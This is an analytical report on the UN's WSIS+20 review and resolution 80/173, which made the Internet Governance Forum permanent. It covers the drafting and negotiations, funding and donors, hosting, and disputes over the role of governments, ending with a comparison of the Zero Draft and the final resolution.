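# The WSIS+20 review and the future of the Internet Governance Forum

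## What was reviewed, and how the review ran

On 17 December 2025 the UN General Assembly concluded its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) by adopting resolution 80/173 without a vote. The resolution, *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), made the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) a permanent forum of the United Nations. The IGF is a yearly UN meeting on Internet policy that anyone may attend.

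### The Summit and its unfinished argument

The Summit met twice, in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. Governments agreed to aim for a "people-centred, inclusive and development-oriented" information society and set out 18 areas for policy work, called action lines. They also committed themselves to "multistakeholder" participation, in which business, civil society and technical and academic experts take part alongside governments. In "multilateral" processes, by contrast, only governments negotiate and decide. In *The World Summit on the Information Society*, an essay for the civil-society network APC, David Souter calls the Summit a turning point in international thinking but recalls intense arguments in both phases. About 15 per cent of the world's people used the Internet when the Summit ended, compared with 74 per cent by 2025.

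The Geneva summit left open how to pay for networks in poorer countries and who should govern the Internet. Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor at Aarhus and a former board member of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates Internet domain names, describes in CircleID's *WSIS+20* how a separate group took up each question before the Tunis summit. The work on funding led to a voluntary Digital Solidarity Fund, which ended in 2009. Governance was the harder question. Non-governmental organisations ran the network's critical resources from day to day, and some governments wanted an intergovernmental council for the Internet. The UN Secretary-General appointed a Working Group on Internet Governance, which proposed a forum for discussion but did not settle what role governments should play.

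The Tunis Agenda, the Summit's main text of 2005, includes much of the group's report, including a definition of Internet governance that states reaffirmed word for word twenty years later. It defines Internet governance as the shared principles, norms, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that governments, business and civil society develop and apply "in their respective roles", and that shape how the Internet evolves and how people use it. This covers far more than domain names and network addresses. William Drake of the Columbia Institute for Tele-Information, in a mailing-list exchange that began with Fiona Alexander's *Thoughts on WSIS+20 elements paper* (2025), recalled that the definition was deliberately broad, to reject the 1990s view that Internet governance concerned only technical management. But the definition does not specify each group's role, and the governments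 had not agreed on what those roles were.

The Forum was a compromise. The Tunis summit asked the Secretary-General to convene a body that would be "multilateral, multistakeholder, democratic and transparent". Paragraph 72 of the Tunis Agenda lists its twelve tasks, which include discussing public policy issues, bringing together bodies whose work overlaps, helping developing countries take part, identifying emerging issues and publishing its proceedings. The Forum may make recommendations "where appropriate", but it adopts no resolutions or treaties. Governments that wanted a say over the Internet therefore gained a UN venue in which to raise almost any grievance, while those that feared intergovernmental control could be confident that nothing said there would bind anyone. The Assembly first gave the Forum five years, then renewed it for five more in 2010 and ten more in 2015, so its mandate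 was due to end in 2025.

### What the Forum consists of

Over those two decades the Forum grew well beyond a conference, though the annual meeting, which began in Athens in 2006 and reached Lillestrøm in Norway in 2025, is still its centre. According to the Forum, the Secretary-General appoints a Multistakeholder Advisory Group (MAG) of 40 people from governments, business, civil society and the technical and academic communities, and replaces a third of them each year. The MAG plans the programme, whose workshops come mostly from open calls for proposals. The Secretary-General added a Leadership Panel in 2022, with ten appointed members and five who hold seats because of their office. Its job is to take ideas from the Forum to the bodies that can act on them. A small secretariat in Geneva supports this work under the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA).

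Smaller groups continue the work between meetings. In February 2026 these included 32 "dynamic coalitions", which are self-organised groups on subjects such as child safety or access for people with disabilities, and best practice forums and policy networks supervised by the MAG. National, regional and youth forums follow the same model and run themselves. States counted more than 170 such forums in the 2025 resolution, and the secretariat recognised over 178 two months later.

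The yearly meeting produces a chair's summary and, since 2017, a set of "Messages" that condense the discussions. The Forum has no power to decide anything itself, but argues that it is useful because it informs and inspires people who do. That is plausible but hard to check, which helps explain why disputes about the Forum have often been about its form and seldom about its results.

### The Commission's report and a vote in April

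At the ten-year review in 2015, the Assembly asked for another high-level meeting in 2025. The Commission on Science and Technology for Development (CSTD), the UN body that monitors follow-up to the Summit on behalf of the Economic and Social Council, began the preparation. It published a twenty-year review report, with Souter as lead author, and considered a long draft resolution on the Summit's results at its session of 7 to 11 April 2025.

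In the Atlantic Council's *How the US retreat from the UN endangers the future*, Konstantinos Komaitis recounts that the United States called for a vote, for the first time in the Commission's twenty years of reviewing the Summit, and lost by 33 to 1. Its objections had little to do with the Internet. The US delegation rejected references to the Sustainable Development Goals, climate change and diversity policies, but also called for the protection of the multistakeholder model. Komaitis doubted that these positions were compatible, since many developing countries value open Internet governance only insofar as it serves development. He feared that the US was making it easier for China and Russia to gain influence.

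The draft was mostly about fitting the UN's digital processes together. In September 2024 member states had adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that covered much of the Summit's ground and added new topics such as artificial intelligence. In its *Report on the twenty-eighth session* (2025), the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development proposed to build the Compact's commitments into the Summit's existing machinery to avoid duplication. According to *ECOSOC adopts CSTD draft resolution on WSIS outcomes implementation* (2025), by CADE, a civil-society project on digital governance, the bodies responsible for the action lines would take on the Compact's commitments, and the UN's inter-agency group on the information society would gain members and draw up a joint roadmap. The Commission also wanted a stronger role for itself. CADE gives the same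 count of the April vote and adds that the Economic and Social Council adopted the resolution on 29 July by consensus and without discussion, despite the lone US objection in April.

### From the Elements Paper to the second revision

The Assembly had already set the rules for the review in resolution 79/277 of 27 March 2025. CADE's *UN General Assembly adopts resolution on WSIS+20 review modalities* explains that the review would end in a two-day high-level meeting on 16 and 17 December. Governments would prepare the meeting among themselves, taking account of contributions from everyone else. Two UN ambassadors, Suela Janina of Albania and Ekitela Lokaale of Kenya, ran the consultations and drafted the text as co-facilitators.

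On 20 June they published an Elements Paper, a list of issues in fifteen sections. Alexander, a policy strategist at American University, went through it the next day. The first seven sections each ended with a request for views on topics such as how to strengthen digital capacity, give small enterprises fair access to the digital economy, reduce the sector's environmental impact, and increase targeted financing for poorer countries. The later sections mostly contained promises of proposals. The section on Internet governance had no questions, only notice that the first full draft would deal with the renewal of the IGF's mandate and with "enhanced cooperation", the Tunis Agenda's disputed phrase for giving governments an equal role in international Internet policy.

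Alexander welcomed the paragraphs' clear recognition of the Forum, but criticized one for repeating a 2003 sentence that the governance of the Internet should be "multilateral, transparent and democratic" without the qualifications governments had since agreed. The choice of which earlier text to copy can strongly affect the outcome of a negotiation, even if it looks pedantic to someone outside the UN, because delegations defend "agreed language" from earlier texts.

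Five days later the co-facilitators took questions at the IGF in Lillestrøm. In the transcript of Digital Watch's *WSIS+20 Open Consultation session with Co-Facilitators* (2025), Janina promised a draft by mid-August and further consultations, some of them online so that more people could join. Lokaale wanted to build on twenty years of progress without reviving old controversies. UN DESA's *Summary of the WSIS+20 Open Consultation session with Co-Facilitators* (2025) records strong agreement on a permanent mandate for the Forum with sustainable funding, and calls for firmer language on human rights. People who had travelled to the IGF were likely to want it to continue, so their agreement was weak evidence of what governments would accept in New York, although it proved a good guide on this one point.

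The co-facilitators went to Geneva in July for the WSIS Forum, a separate annual event on the Summit's development goals. A joint online consultation on the Elements Paper was meant to bring governments and everyone else together. Digital Watch counted 66 speakers, 32 of them from civil society and 15 from governments. Alexander complained during the session that governments made up only 15 per cent of the 91 speakers on the original list. Most speakers wanted a permanent IGF. They disagreed about enhanced cooperation, how far to hold technology companies to account, and whether markets or public money should finance digital development.

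The Zero Draft, the first complete text of the outcome document, appeared at the end of August. It drew more than 100 written comments, according to Kleinwächter, and the co-facilitators worked some of the criticism into a first revision, Rev.1, on 7 November. Rev.2 is dated 3 December, which left delegations less than a week to study it before the final talks.

### Nine days in December

Those talks opened at UN headquarters on Tuesday 9 December. Kleinwächter writes that most delegations seemed content with Rev.2 until they began going through its twenty pages line by line. By Thursday they had put most of its 127 paragraphs in brackets, which the UN uses to mark words that someone does not accept.

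Nobody challenged the proposal to make the Forum permanent. Negotiators disagreed partly about two questions left over from 2003. The G77 and China, the main negotiating group of developing countries, insisted on a task force to find money for digital development, while the US, the EU and the UK opposed a new independent institution. They eventually compromised on an internal task force at the International Telecommunication Union. Some governments also wanted a separate track for themselves within the Forum. Many other disputes, over gender, climate, sanctions, disinformation and the role of the UN's human rights office, had more to do with the general state of the UN.

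The co-facilitators responded on Thursday with a third revision of the outcome document (Rev.3), stamped "11 December 2025 8pm". They put it under a silence procedure, in which a text counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. Delegations were to meet again at 3pm on Friday, so they had at most nineteen hours to read the new text and consult their capitals.

Rev.3 gave something to both the US and developing countries. Its preamble dropped Rev.2's reaffirmation of the Global Digital Compact and only welcomed the summit where the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, the wider agreement to which the Compact is annexed. This suited the US, which opposed references to the Compact. For developing countries, Rev.3 added a sentence warning that digitalisation could outpace countries without adequate "means of implementation", the UN's term for money, technology and training.

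A handful of governments objected under the silence procedure on Friday, and Kleinwächter reports that they challenged 55 of the 127 paragraphs. The US said it could not support the document and indicated that it would probably call for a vote. Kleinwächter describes the whole review as on the brink of collapse. He is the only source for the figure of 55, and he presumably got it second-hand, since he was writing from outside government. The dates on the drafts support his sequence of events.

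Judging by the result in April, the resolution might have passed even if it had been put to a vote. But a vote could itself be counted as a failure of the review, because it would have ended the practice of agreeing the Summit's texts by consensus. The texts are not binding, so most of their authority comes from general agreement. A group of leading American technology organisations evidently thought the risk was real, and wrote to the State Department asking it to keep supporting the IGF and the multistakeholder approach.

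Over the weekend the co-facilitators spoke separately with the governments that had objected and produced a fourth revision of the outcome document (Rev.4), dated 13 December. Paragraph 5 shows how the text changed between revisions. Rev.2 promised attention to the needs of developing countries and named African countries among them. Rev.3 omitted African countries and added middle-income countries. Rev.4 included both, along with countries in conflict, countries struck by natural disasters, and "countries and territories under foreign occupation". The phrase about occupation remained in the resolution, and Israel dissociated itself from it on the day of adoption.

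Rev.4 also met opposition. The President of the General Assembly, Annalena Baerbock, then took over and settled a final version overnight. Delegations received it on Tuesday 16 December, as the high-level meeting was opening.

For most of the next two days nobody outside the US delegation knew what it would do. It did not speak on Tuesday, nor on Wednesday morning. On Wednesday afternoon, as the transcript in Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) shows, it took the floor as the last speaker in the debate, listed its reservations and let it be known that it had not called a vote. Three more delegations explained their positions. The chair then asked whether the Assembly wished to adopt the draft, heard no objection, and declared it adopted. (The IGF's own background paper gives the date as 16 December, but the resolution and the meeting record both have the 17th.)

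Adoption by this kind of consensus means that no state asked for a vote, though some may still have disagreed with the text. Argentina distanced itself from the Global Digital Compact and the whole 2030 development agenda, Russia from paragraphs on information integrity, Saudi Arabia from language on sexual and gender-based violence, and Iran from the human rights section. The G77 and China regretted that the text omitted the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which richer countries carry more of a shared burden.

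### Who was in the room

The review ran on two tracks. In the first, companies, campaigners, engineers and academics could comment on the Elements Paper, the Zero Draft and Rev.1, in writing and in open sessions. The co-facilitators took up some of their proposals, but few governments attended the sessions. In the second, only governments negotiated the wording, although the Forum itself is open to everyone, and nobody else could observe the final round.

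The co-facilitators fully supported an Informal Multistakeholder Sounding Board, which was supposed to connect the two tracks. Its members published statements, held "office hours" for anyone who wanted to raise a point, and tried to draw governments into the wider discussion. They could not attend the negotiations, even as silent observers. Kleinwächter thinks the Board was a good idea but had limited success, and would like future negotiations to use something similar. Timing seems to have limited the Board as much as lack of access did. It could pass on views between June and early December, while the drafts were changing slowly, but could do little once they were changing overnight.

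Some governments also found the last stage opaque. India told the Assembly that the process "could have been handled in a more transparent and organized manner", and argued that better organisation could have made the text clearer on the primary role of states in global decision-making. Israel regretted the lack of transparency in the final stage and said that reaching consensus in this way had not built trust among member states or between them and the UN Secretariat. Iran complained that the last week had lacked an inclusive and predictable framework, that a section had disappeared at the final stage, and that provisions without general support had stayed in.

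These three agree on little else, so their complaint is harder to dismiss as coming from one losing side. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, made the point more generally, asking for "equal sharing of information among all members". The process in the last five days partly explains the complaint. After some states broke the silence procedure, the co-facilitators negotiated separately with them, and the President's text followed overnight. A delegation that had raised no objection on Friday may well have had less influence over the final wording than one that had.

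## What a permanent Forum means, and who pays for it

In paragraph 115 of UN DESA's *Zero Draft* (2025), the decision to make the Forum permanent was a single sentence: the IGF "shall be made a permanent forum of the United Nations". Paragraph 99 of the final resolution keeps that sentence and adds that DESA will continue to host the secretariat "on a stable and sustainable basis with appropriate staffing and resources", in line with the UN's budgetary procedures. The companion paragraph on future funding, number 103 in the resolution, also changed from the draft.

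| Text | Permanence | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Draft, August 2025 | The bare sentence | Invites the Secretary-General to make proposals |
| Rev.1, 7 November | No change | No change |
| Rev.2, 3 December | Adds the DESA secretariat, a stable basis, staffing and resources, and budgetary procedures | Sets a deadline, the Assembly's eightieth session, and asks for a mix of core UN funding and voluntary contributions |
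| Rev.3, 11 December | DESA "hosts" the secretariat | Keeps the mix; DESA is to help with the proposal |
| Rev.4, 13 December | No change | Drops the mix; keeps the deadline |
| Resolution 80/173, 17 December | No change | No change |

Rev.1, which UN DESA (2025) published in November, left both paragraphs unchanged. Almost all the changes came in UN DESA's Rev.2. As CADE's *Revision 2 of the WSIS+20 outcome document released* (2025) notes, the Forum then relied entirely on extrabudgetary funding (voluntary contributions from outside the UN's regular budget). A promise of "core UN funding" would therefore have been a real change.

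UN DESA's *WSIS+20 Rev3* (2025) still contained the promise on Thursday 11 December. Two days later, after some governments had broken the silence procedure, UN DESA's *WSIS+20 Rev4* (2025) omitted it. It is not clear who wanted it removed. The deletion need not reflect hostility to the Forum, since budget questions belong to the Assembly's Fifth Committee and delegations often resist committing money in advance in other texts. But it means that governments never agreed, even in principle, how much of the cost the regular budget should cover.

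### What the resolution guarantees

The resolution makes the Forum permanent in that it removes the Forum's expiry date and gives it a fixed place in the UN. People can also take "permanent" to mean that the Forum's money is assured or that it is certain to meet every year, but the resolution guarantees neither.

The Forum's mandate no longer has an expiry date, so the Forum continues if nobody acts. The mandate would have lapsed if the UN General Assembly had failed to reach agreement in 2025. The Assembly could still abolish or reshape the Forum by resolution, but a government would have to propose this and win support. An obvious occasion would be the next full review of the Summit's outcomes, which the Assembly set for 2035.

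The Forum's place in the UN is firmer than before, though the change is smaller than it looks. DESA already supported the secretariat, but the UN treated the Internet Governance Forum as an "extra-budgetary project", with a project document and a trust fund. The final text also ranks the Forum higher than the early drafts did. The Zero Draft called it a "unique" platform for discussing Internet governance, Rev.2 called it "unique and global", and the versions from Rev.4 onwards called it the "primary" multistakeholder platform. That could matter when other UN bodies take up the same subjects.

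The reference to budgetary procedures means that the secretariat has to request funding and governments can refuse it. The resolution mentions the Forum's "annual meetings" only in a request that the Forum report on their results. No country has to host one.

### Would a deadline have been better?

Supporters of a permanent Forum argued that an expiring mandate makes it hard to plan and raise money, and that each renewal exposes the Forum to bargaining over other issues.

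In its last year under the old mandate, the Forum put some of its effort into the question of its own future, which gives some support to the point about planning. According to the annual progress report of the IGF (2026), the Secretary-General chose all 40 members of the 2025 MAG from former MAG members and members of the working group that had prepared the Forum's creation, instead of renewing only part of the group as usual. This was meant to keep experienced people in place during the review and save time before an early annual meeting in June. The secretariat also documented twenty years of achievements, ran discussions on the review and organised side events in New York.

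But the mandate that ended in 2025 had lasted ten years, long enough for a multi-year plan. Experts were still recommending one in April 2026, when DESA gathered them in New York to discuss how to carry out the permanent mandate. According to the IGF's *Internet Governance Forum Expert Group Meeting* (2026), they proposed a three-year cycle for the work between meetings and an earlier start on each year's programme. An approaching deadline can explain disruption in the mandate's final year, but it hardly explains why there was no multi-year plan in 2018, for example.

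The funding argument is weaker still, at least for the secretariat. The IGF's *Interim Statement of Income and Expenditure* (2026) shows that donors gave $2,424,841 to the trust fund in 2025, when the mandate was about to run out, and that the Forum spent $1,903,939. It ended the year with $3,247,850 available, enough for about twenty months at that rate of spending. Uncertainty about the mandate had not driven donors away, though it may have added to the balance by making the secretariat cautious about hiring.

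Bargaining was the more serious danger. The December talks nearly failed over matters that had little to do with the Forum, and if they had failed, the Forum could have lost its mandate even though nobody openly wanted to close it. Now that it is permanent, it would continue even if governments agreed on nothing in 2035. They can still bargain over its budget, however, and if the Forum relies on the regular budget, they can do so every year, whereas its last renewal lasted ten years.

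The usual objection to permanence is that a body with no deadline has less reason to reform. CircleID's *IGF Paper beyond permanence* (2026) can be used to support a version of this objection. It notes that the resolution largely reaffirmed a twenty-year-old framework, and cites Souter's remark that today's digital society is "virtually unrecognizable" from that of the Summit. The Forum's twelve tasks date from 2005, and permanence makes governments less likely to revisit them.

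Deadlines did not produce much clarity either. While its mandate was temporary, the Forum received recommendations for improvement from a CSTD working group, held a retreat in 2016 and went through another expert meeting in 2022. The experts who met in April 2026 still wanted clearer roles for the MAG and the Leadership Panel, and a clearer purpose for the groups that work between meetings. They asked for a review of each structure's purpose before any redesign, and for measures of the Forum's impact. Their report has nearly seventy numbered points, so permanence has not ended the discussion of reform. It is unclear whether anyone will act on the report, since it gives only points of broad agreement and leaves the timetable to a later work plan. The resolution requires only that the Forum report each year to the CSTD on its progress.

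Critics can also object that permanence brings bureaucracy and government control. The Forum already pays for some bureaucracy. In 2025 the UN charged its trust fund $219,023 in support costs, or 13 per cent of direct spending. The risk of government control depends on where the money comes from. Anyone may give to the trust fund, including companies and technical organisations, but only governments decide on the UN's regular budget. Moving the Forum to the regular budget would give it steadier income, but it would also give states a new way to influence it, even if its meetings stayed as open as before.

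### Did any government oppose it?

The drafts support Kleinwächter's claim that nobody challenged permanence. The sentence making the Forum permanent is identical in every version from the Zero Draft to the resolution, although negotiators rewrote much of the text around it. No draft included another ten-year term as an alternative.

The governments' public statements fit this. Global Partners Digital (2025), a digital rights organisation, reports that the EU and others supported a permanent Forum and wanted to keep the multistakeholder principles that had developed around the Summit. Digital Watch's *Morning session* reports that many speakers at the high-level meeting welcomed the permanent mandate. India called it an important step that would make participation by developing countries more predictable, but also insisted on the primary role of states in global decisions. Saudi Arabia listed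 the paragraphs it objected to, and paragraph 99 was not among them. Digital Watch's summary of the closing session records no objection to permanence from Russia, Iran or the G77 and China, though they complained about other parts of the text.

The G77's doubts were about who benefits. Global Partners Digital describes concern among G77 members about a "governance deficit", in which governments and companies in richer countries increasingly shape decisions that affect developing ones. Members raised this most sharply in the debates over multistakeholder participation and the Forum's future, where the proposal for a dialogue among governments became the main point of contention. A country that shares this concern may still want the Forum to last, since it is one of the few places where a small country's officials can question a large technology company.

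The United States' position is harder to interpret. It began its explanation of position on 17 December by supporting innovation, connectivity and a "free, open, and multi-stakeholder approach" to information technology. Its first and most important reservation was about international organisations setting a standard "that legitimizes international governance of the Internet". For that reason, it opposed references to the Global Digital Compact, the Summit of the Future and the UN's new scientific panel on AI. It strongly supported a multistakeholder model that preserves sovereignty and protects fundamental rights, and rejected the resolution's AI fellowship and research programme as more bureaucracy.

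In the rest of its statement, the US said that the references to disinformation, misinformation and hate speech threatened free speech. It defended intellectual property and wanted innovation to rest on "voluntary and mutually agreed terms". It objected to references to climate change, gender, diversity policies and the right to development, calling them "divisive social themes", and defended economic sanctions as lawful and effective. It interpreted the phrase about foreign occupation in paragraph 5 as dependent on the situation, and stated that the resolution changed no state's rights or obligations under international law. It dissociated itself from any language contrary to these positions.

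The statement never mentions the IGF or paragraph 99. Its last sentence on dissociation is open-ended, so a US delegation could later call the Forum a form of international governance and cite the sentence against paying for it from the regular budget. That would be an awkward argument, because the Forum makes no decisions and fits the model that the US supports. On the public evidence, no state opposed permanence, and the disagreements were about its terms. The final negotiations were closed, so a government may have raised doubts in private, but any such doubts did not visibly change the sentence on permanence.

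### Six posts and a shortage of cash

Just before the Assembly adopted the resolution, the UN Secretariat read out what paragraphs 99 and 103 would cost. The total was $1,429,100:

- $1,266,400 for DESA, including six posts: one director, three professional staff and two general service staff;
- $153,200 for the department that services the Assembly and UN conferences;
- $5,500 for the communications department;
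- $4,000 for the UN Office at Geneva.

Both paragraphs concern the Forum, so the whole sum does too. The figures exclude staff assessment, an internal UN levy on salaries. The Secretariat gave no estimate for the 2035 review because nobody has yet decided what form that meeting will take.

This was an estimate, and the Assembly did not grant the money by adopting the resolution. The Secretariat would have to include the costs for 2027 and later years in each year's proposed budget. It also warned that carrying out the work would depend on "adequate liquidity". The UN can run short of cash even with an approved budget, because member states often pay their dues late.

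Governments made the Forum permanent at a poor time, thirteen days before they finished negotiating a smaller UN budget for 2026 on 30 December. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the budget largely followed the Secretary-General's proposal to cut resources by 15 per cent and posts by almost 19 per cent. The Forum's $1.4 million is about 0.04 per cent of that budget, so the amount was hardly an obstacle. Six new posts are harder to defend when other departments are losing nearly one in five of their posts.

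By April the Forum was lowering expectations. The expert meeting's report calls for "clear communication" to the community that the regular budget will probably provide only partial support, and that voluntary money will still pay for most of the staff, premises and activities. This is hard to reconcile with DESA's December estimate of $1,266,400, which is about two-thirds of what the trust fund spent in 2025 and slightly more than its entire staff bill of $1,170,062. The experts presumably expected either a smaller grant than DESA had estimated or a more expensive Forum.

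The Secretary-General's proposal for sustainable funding was due before the Assembly's eightieth session ended in September 2026.

### The donors

For the time being the Forum still depends on the people who have always paid for it, and they are a narrow group. The IGF's *Status of donors contributions* (2026) gives totals since 2006, as of February 2026. The nine largest donors are:

| Donor | Total since 2006 |
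|---|---|
| Finland | $2,727,730 |
| European Commission | $2,641,969 |
| ICANN | $1,564,120 |
| Germany | $1,427,950 |
| Netherlands | $1,345,007 |
| Number Resource Organization | $1,264,946 |
| Switzerland | $1,001,793 |
| Internet Society | $847,000 |
| United Kingdom | $716,143 |

Six of the nine donors are European governments or the European Commission. The other three help run or promote the Internet: ICANN; the Number Resource Organization, which represents the registries that hand out network addresses; and the Internet Society, a non-profit that campaigns for an open Internet. These donors have an interest in keeping Internet governance multistakeholder, and most of them could stop paying without asking anyone else. Rosas (2025) of the Internet Society called the Assembly's decision "a significant victory" in *WSIS+20 Reaffirms Multistakeholder Governance and a Lasting IGF*.

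Permanence seems to have attracted money. CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million to support long-term future of Internet Governance Forum* reports that ICANN's board approved the contribution after the review, and that ICANN itself linked it to the review. The money is for the secretariat's administration, training, work with governments of developing countries and preparation for future discussions on Internet governance. It is more than half of what the trust fund spent in 2025.

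It also makes the Forum more dependent on ICANN, whose work it discusses. One of the Forum's twelve tasks is to discuss "critical Internet resources", which include the domain names that ICANN coordinates. There is no sign that ICANN's gifts have influenced the programme, but a government that already suspects the Forum of serving the existing order will not be reassured by the list of donors. This is a good argument for funding the Forum from the UN regular budget, to which every member state contributes.

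The experts advised combining regular-budget support, voluntary contributions and partnerships, and approaching telecommunications operators and technology companies. Governments had deleted the same mix, with less emphasis on business, from the resolution in December. National and regional forums also need money. In its June *Public Statement by the Internet Governance Forum Support Association* (2026), IGFSA, which collects small donations for these forums, appealed for continued contributions from governments, companies and everyone else.

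### A year without a host

The trust fund pays for the secretariat, fellowships and the travel of MAG members from developing countries. Most of the annual meeting's cost falls outside the fund, because the host government pays for the venue and conference under an agreement with DESA. The Forum's yearly cost is therefore well above the $1.9 million in its accounts, and each meeting depends on a country volunteering to host.

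The Forum had met every year since 2006, always finding a volunteer host in time, although in 2020 it met only online. In February 2026, two months after the Assembly had made the Forum permanent, its website still listed the host of that year's meeting as "To be confirmed". The experts who met in April suggested using a UN regional headquarters whenever no country offers to host. They wanted the meeting to keep moving between regions, because this strengthens local groups and brings in new people. They also proposed that richer or more experienced countries share the hosting with others.

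The meeting eventually went to Nairobi, which had hosted the Forum in 2011. Media Rights Agenda's *Internet Governance Forum Secretariat Issues Call for Session Proposals for 2026 IGF* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December, with participation in person and online. The Forum will meet in its first year as a permanent body, but almost eighteen months after the Lillestrøm meeting.

A UN building would provide a venue, but somebody would still have to pay for the meeting. The Lillestrøm meeting had more than 260 sessions and over 9,000 participants, including those online. The $153,200 that the Secretariat estimated for the UN's conference department would cover little of the cost of an event that size, and the trust fund's balance also has to fund the secretariat.

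## What role governments should have in the Forum

The General Assembly made the Forum permanent without settling whether governments may do anything in it that other participants may not. The dispute goes back to the phrase "enhanced cooperation" in the Tunis Agenda, which some governments regard as an unfulfilled promise.

### A phrase with two readings

Enhanced cooperation comes from paragraphs 68 to 71 of the Agenda. Governments agreed there that they should all have an equal role in international Internet governance, and that they should develop public policy in consultation with everyone else. Enhanced cooperation was supposed to let them do this "on an equal footing" in international public policy on the Internet, but not in day-to-day technical work that has no effect on policy.

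In the 2005 Tunis Agenda, "equal footing" meant equality among governments. At the time, the United States alone supervised ICANN's management of the top level of the domain name system. It gave up that role in 2016, which removed the most obvious inequality, but the argument continues because the Agenda never named a body through which governments would cooperate.

Some governments think enhanced cooperation requires a separate process in which states negotiate Internet policy among themselves, perhaps in a new UN body. Others think it means that everyone already involved, including ICANN and the engineers who write technical standards, should work together better. The Tunis Agenda partly supports both readings. Paragraph 69 is about enabling governments, while paragraph 71 describes a process involving all stakeholders in their respective roles.

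The CSTD has had two working groups on the question, one in 2013 and 2014 and another from 2016 to 2018. Neither agreed on recommendations, and Kleinwächter, in CircleID, calls both reports controversial. The groups had to explain how to carry out a mandate whose meaning their members disputed. Some members wanted a new intergovernmental body, not just improvements to existing organisations, while others thought those organisations were sufficient. Because the groups worked by consensus, each side could block the other's proposals.

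### The case for a stronger governmental role

In their edits to the Zero Draft, which UN DESA published, the G77 and China wanted the Assembly to acknowledge that enhanced cooperation had been "blocked" for two decades. They also wanted to repeat the Tunis paragraphs on the equality of governments at several points in the text.

The G77 bases its argument on sovereignty. Under paragraph 35 of the Tunis Agenda, authority over public policy on the Internet is the sovereign right of states. The G77 wanted to add that states may set national rules for Internet use and govern the digital sphere within their jurisdiction, in line with international law. A right to make national rules does not by itself give governments a special place in an international forum, but the edits also mention problems that national laws cannot solve, such as foreign platforms that answer to no local regulator and sanctions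 that cut off a whole population from applications and online services.

The G77 also argued that developing countries have too little influence where decisions are made. It listed shortages of money, technical capacity, knowledge and investment as barriers to taking part, and asked for more participation in "policy and decision-making". The Forum does not make decisions, so more seats there would not meet that request. ICANN does make decisions, and governments have an advisory committee there.

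This leads to the complaint that a forum without government decisions changes little. The G77 wanted "more actionable outcomes" from the IGF, and changed the Assembly's "welcome" for the Forum's growth to a cooler "note". It also placed a reserve, which withholds agreement only for the time being, on the sentence making the Forum permanent. This suggests that the group hoped to get something in return. Some of the Forum's supporters also doubt its results. Cassa and Esterhuysen (2026) report in *Beyond permanence* that Souter asked a webinar in April how much effect the Forum has on thinking in major governments, the World Bank or the boardrooms of technology companies.

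The G77's edits look like a compilation of members' proposals, and they are not all consistent with each other. One accepts a "multi-stakeholder approach as set out in the WSIS outcomes". Another would let governments use enhanced cooperation to discuss "any issue related to digital world". This goes far beyond what the Summit agreed in 2005 and makes the other side's fears easier to understand.

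According to Kleinwächter, Iran, a G77 member, regretted that the final text had no strong paragraph on enhanced cooperation. He names Russia, which is not in the G77, among the governments unhappy that non-governmental bodies run the Internet's critical resources from day to day. The Regional Commonwealth in the Field of Communications (RCC), which brings together Russia and other post-Soviet states, submitted a ministerial declaration to the review. The RCC's *WSIS+20 Review Concludes as UN General Assembly Adopts Final Resolution by Consensus* (2025) describes the resolution as favouring "a multilateral approach to Internet governance". The adopted wording is "multi-stakeholder", which is close to the opposite, though the RCC's phrase may be a loose translation.

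### The case against a governmental track

Some governments proposed an "IGF governmental track" with a mandate to negotiate recommendations. The G77's edits to the Zero Draft contain no such proposal, so it must have come from individual governments or been introduced later. Kleinwächter, who opposed the track, describes it as a way to bring enhanced cooperation into the Forum by the back door and as a "no-go" for the Forum's supporters.

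Those supporters wanted to protect participation "on an equal footing among all stakeholder groups", as the EU put it in its edits, which UN DESA also published. The Tunis Agenda also uses the phrase "on an equal footing", but with a different meaning. The G77 wants Kenya to count for as much as the United States, whereas the EU wants a university or a network operator to count for as much as a ministry. A forum could in principle offer both kinds of equality, but a track in which only governments negotiate offers only equality among governments.

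Switzerland wanted the text to show consistently that governments are stakeholders too, so in its edits it changed phrases such as "governments and all stakeholders" to "governments and all other stakeholders". It also found it "surprising" that the Zero Draft singled out intergovernmental organisations in a paragraph on coordination. Switzerland and the EU left both paragraphs on enhanced cooperation unchanged, presumably because they could accept the phrase as long as nobody attached a new institution to it.

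The technical community had similar worries. At the April webinar, Desiree Miloshevic-Evans of RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out network addresses in Europe and the Middle East, warned against a drift towards "intergovernmental dominance". CADE's *Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism welcomes WSIS+20 outcome on internet governance* reports that, after the Assembly adopted the resolution, the coalition praised it for recognising multistakeholder governance.

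The objection to a negotiating track is persuasive but limited. The Tunis Agenda already lets the Forum make recommendations where appropriate, so the problem is who would write them. Once governments had a text to negotiate, their officials would arrive with instructions and the text would become the meeting's main result. Everyone else would lobby from outside the room, as they did in New York in December.

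Equal speaking rights do little for a ministry that cannot afford to attend. Cassa and Esterhuysen, who want to keep the Forum free of negotiations, concede that power is unequal between and within the stakeholder groups, and that the multistakeholder approach may legitimise existing arrangements. A governmental track might not help small countries much either, because even with formal equality, larger delegations usually do better in line-by-line drafting.

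### From the Zero Draft to the resolution

The table shows how negotiators handled these demands by comparing UN DESA's Zero Draft with the text that the UN General Assembly adopted.

| Subject | Zero Draft | Resolution 80/173 |
|---|---|---|
| Character of Internet governance | Para. 104: includes "multilateral, transparent, democratic and multi-stakeholder processes" | Para. 91: "global and multi-stakeholder in nature" |
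| State control | Para. 104: rejects "state-controlled or fragmented Internet architectures" | Omitted |
| Enhanced cooperation | Paras. 108–109: follow the Summit's texts; recall the working group | Paras. 91–92: kept |
| Work between organisations | Para. 110: "improve the coordination" | Para. 93: "maintain and improve cooperation" |
| Initiatives since the Summit | Para. 111: recognised | Para. 95: kept |
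| NETmundial+10 guidelines | Absent | Para. 94: noted |
| Governments in the Forum | Para. 117: broader participation, especially from developing countries | Para. 101: adds a "dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders" |

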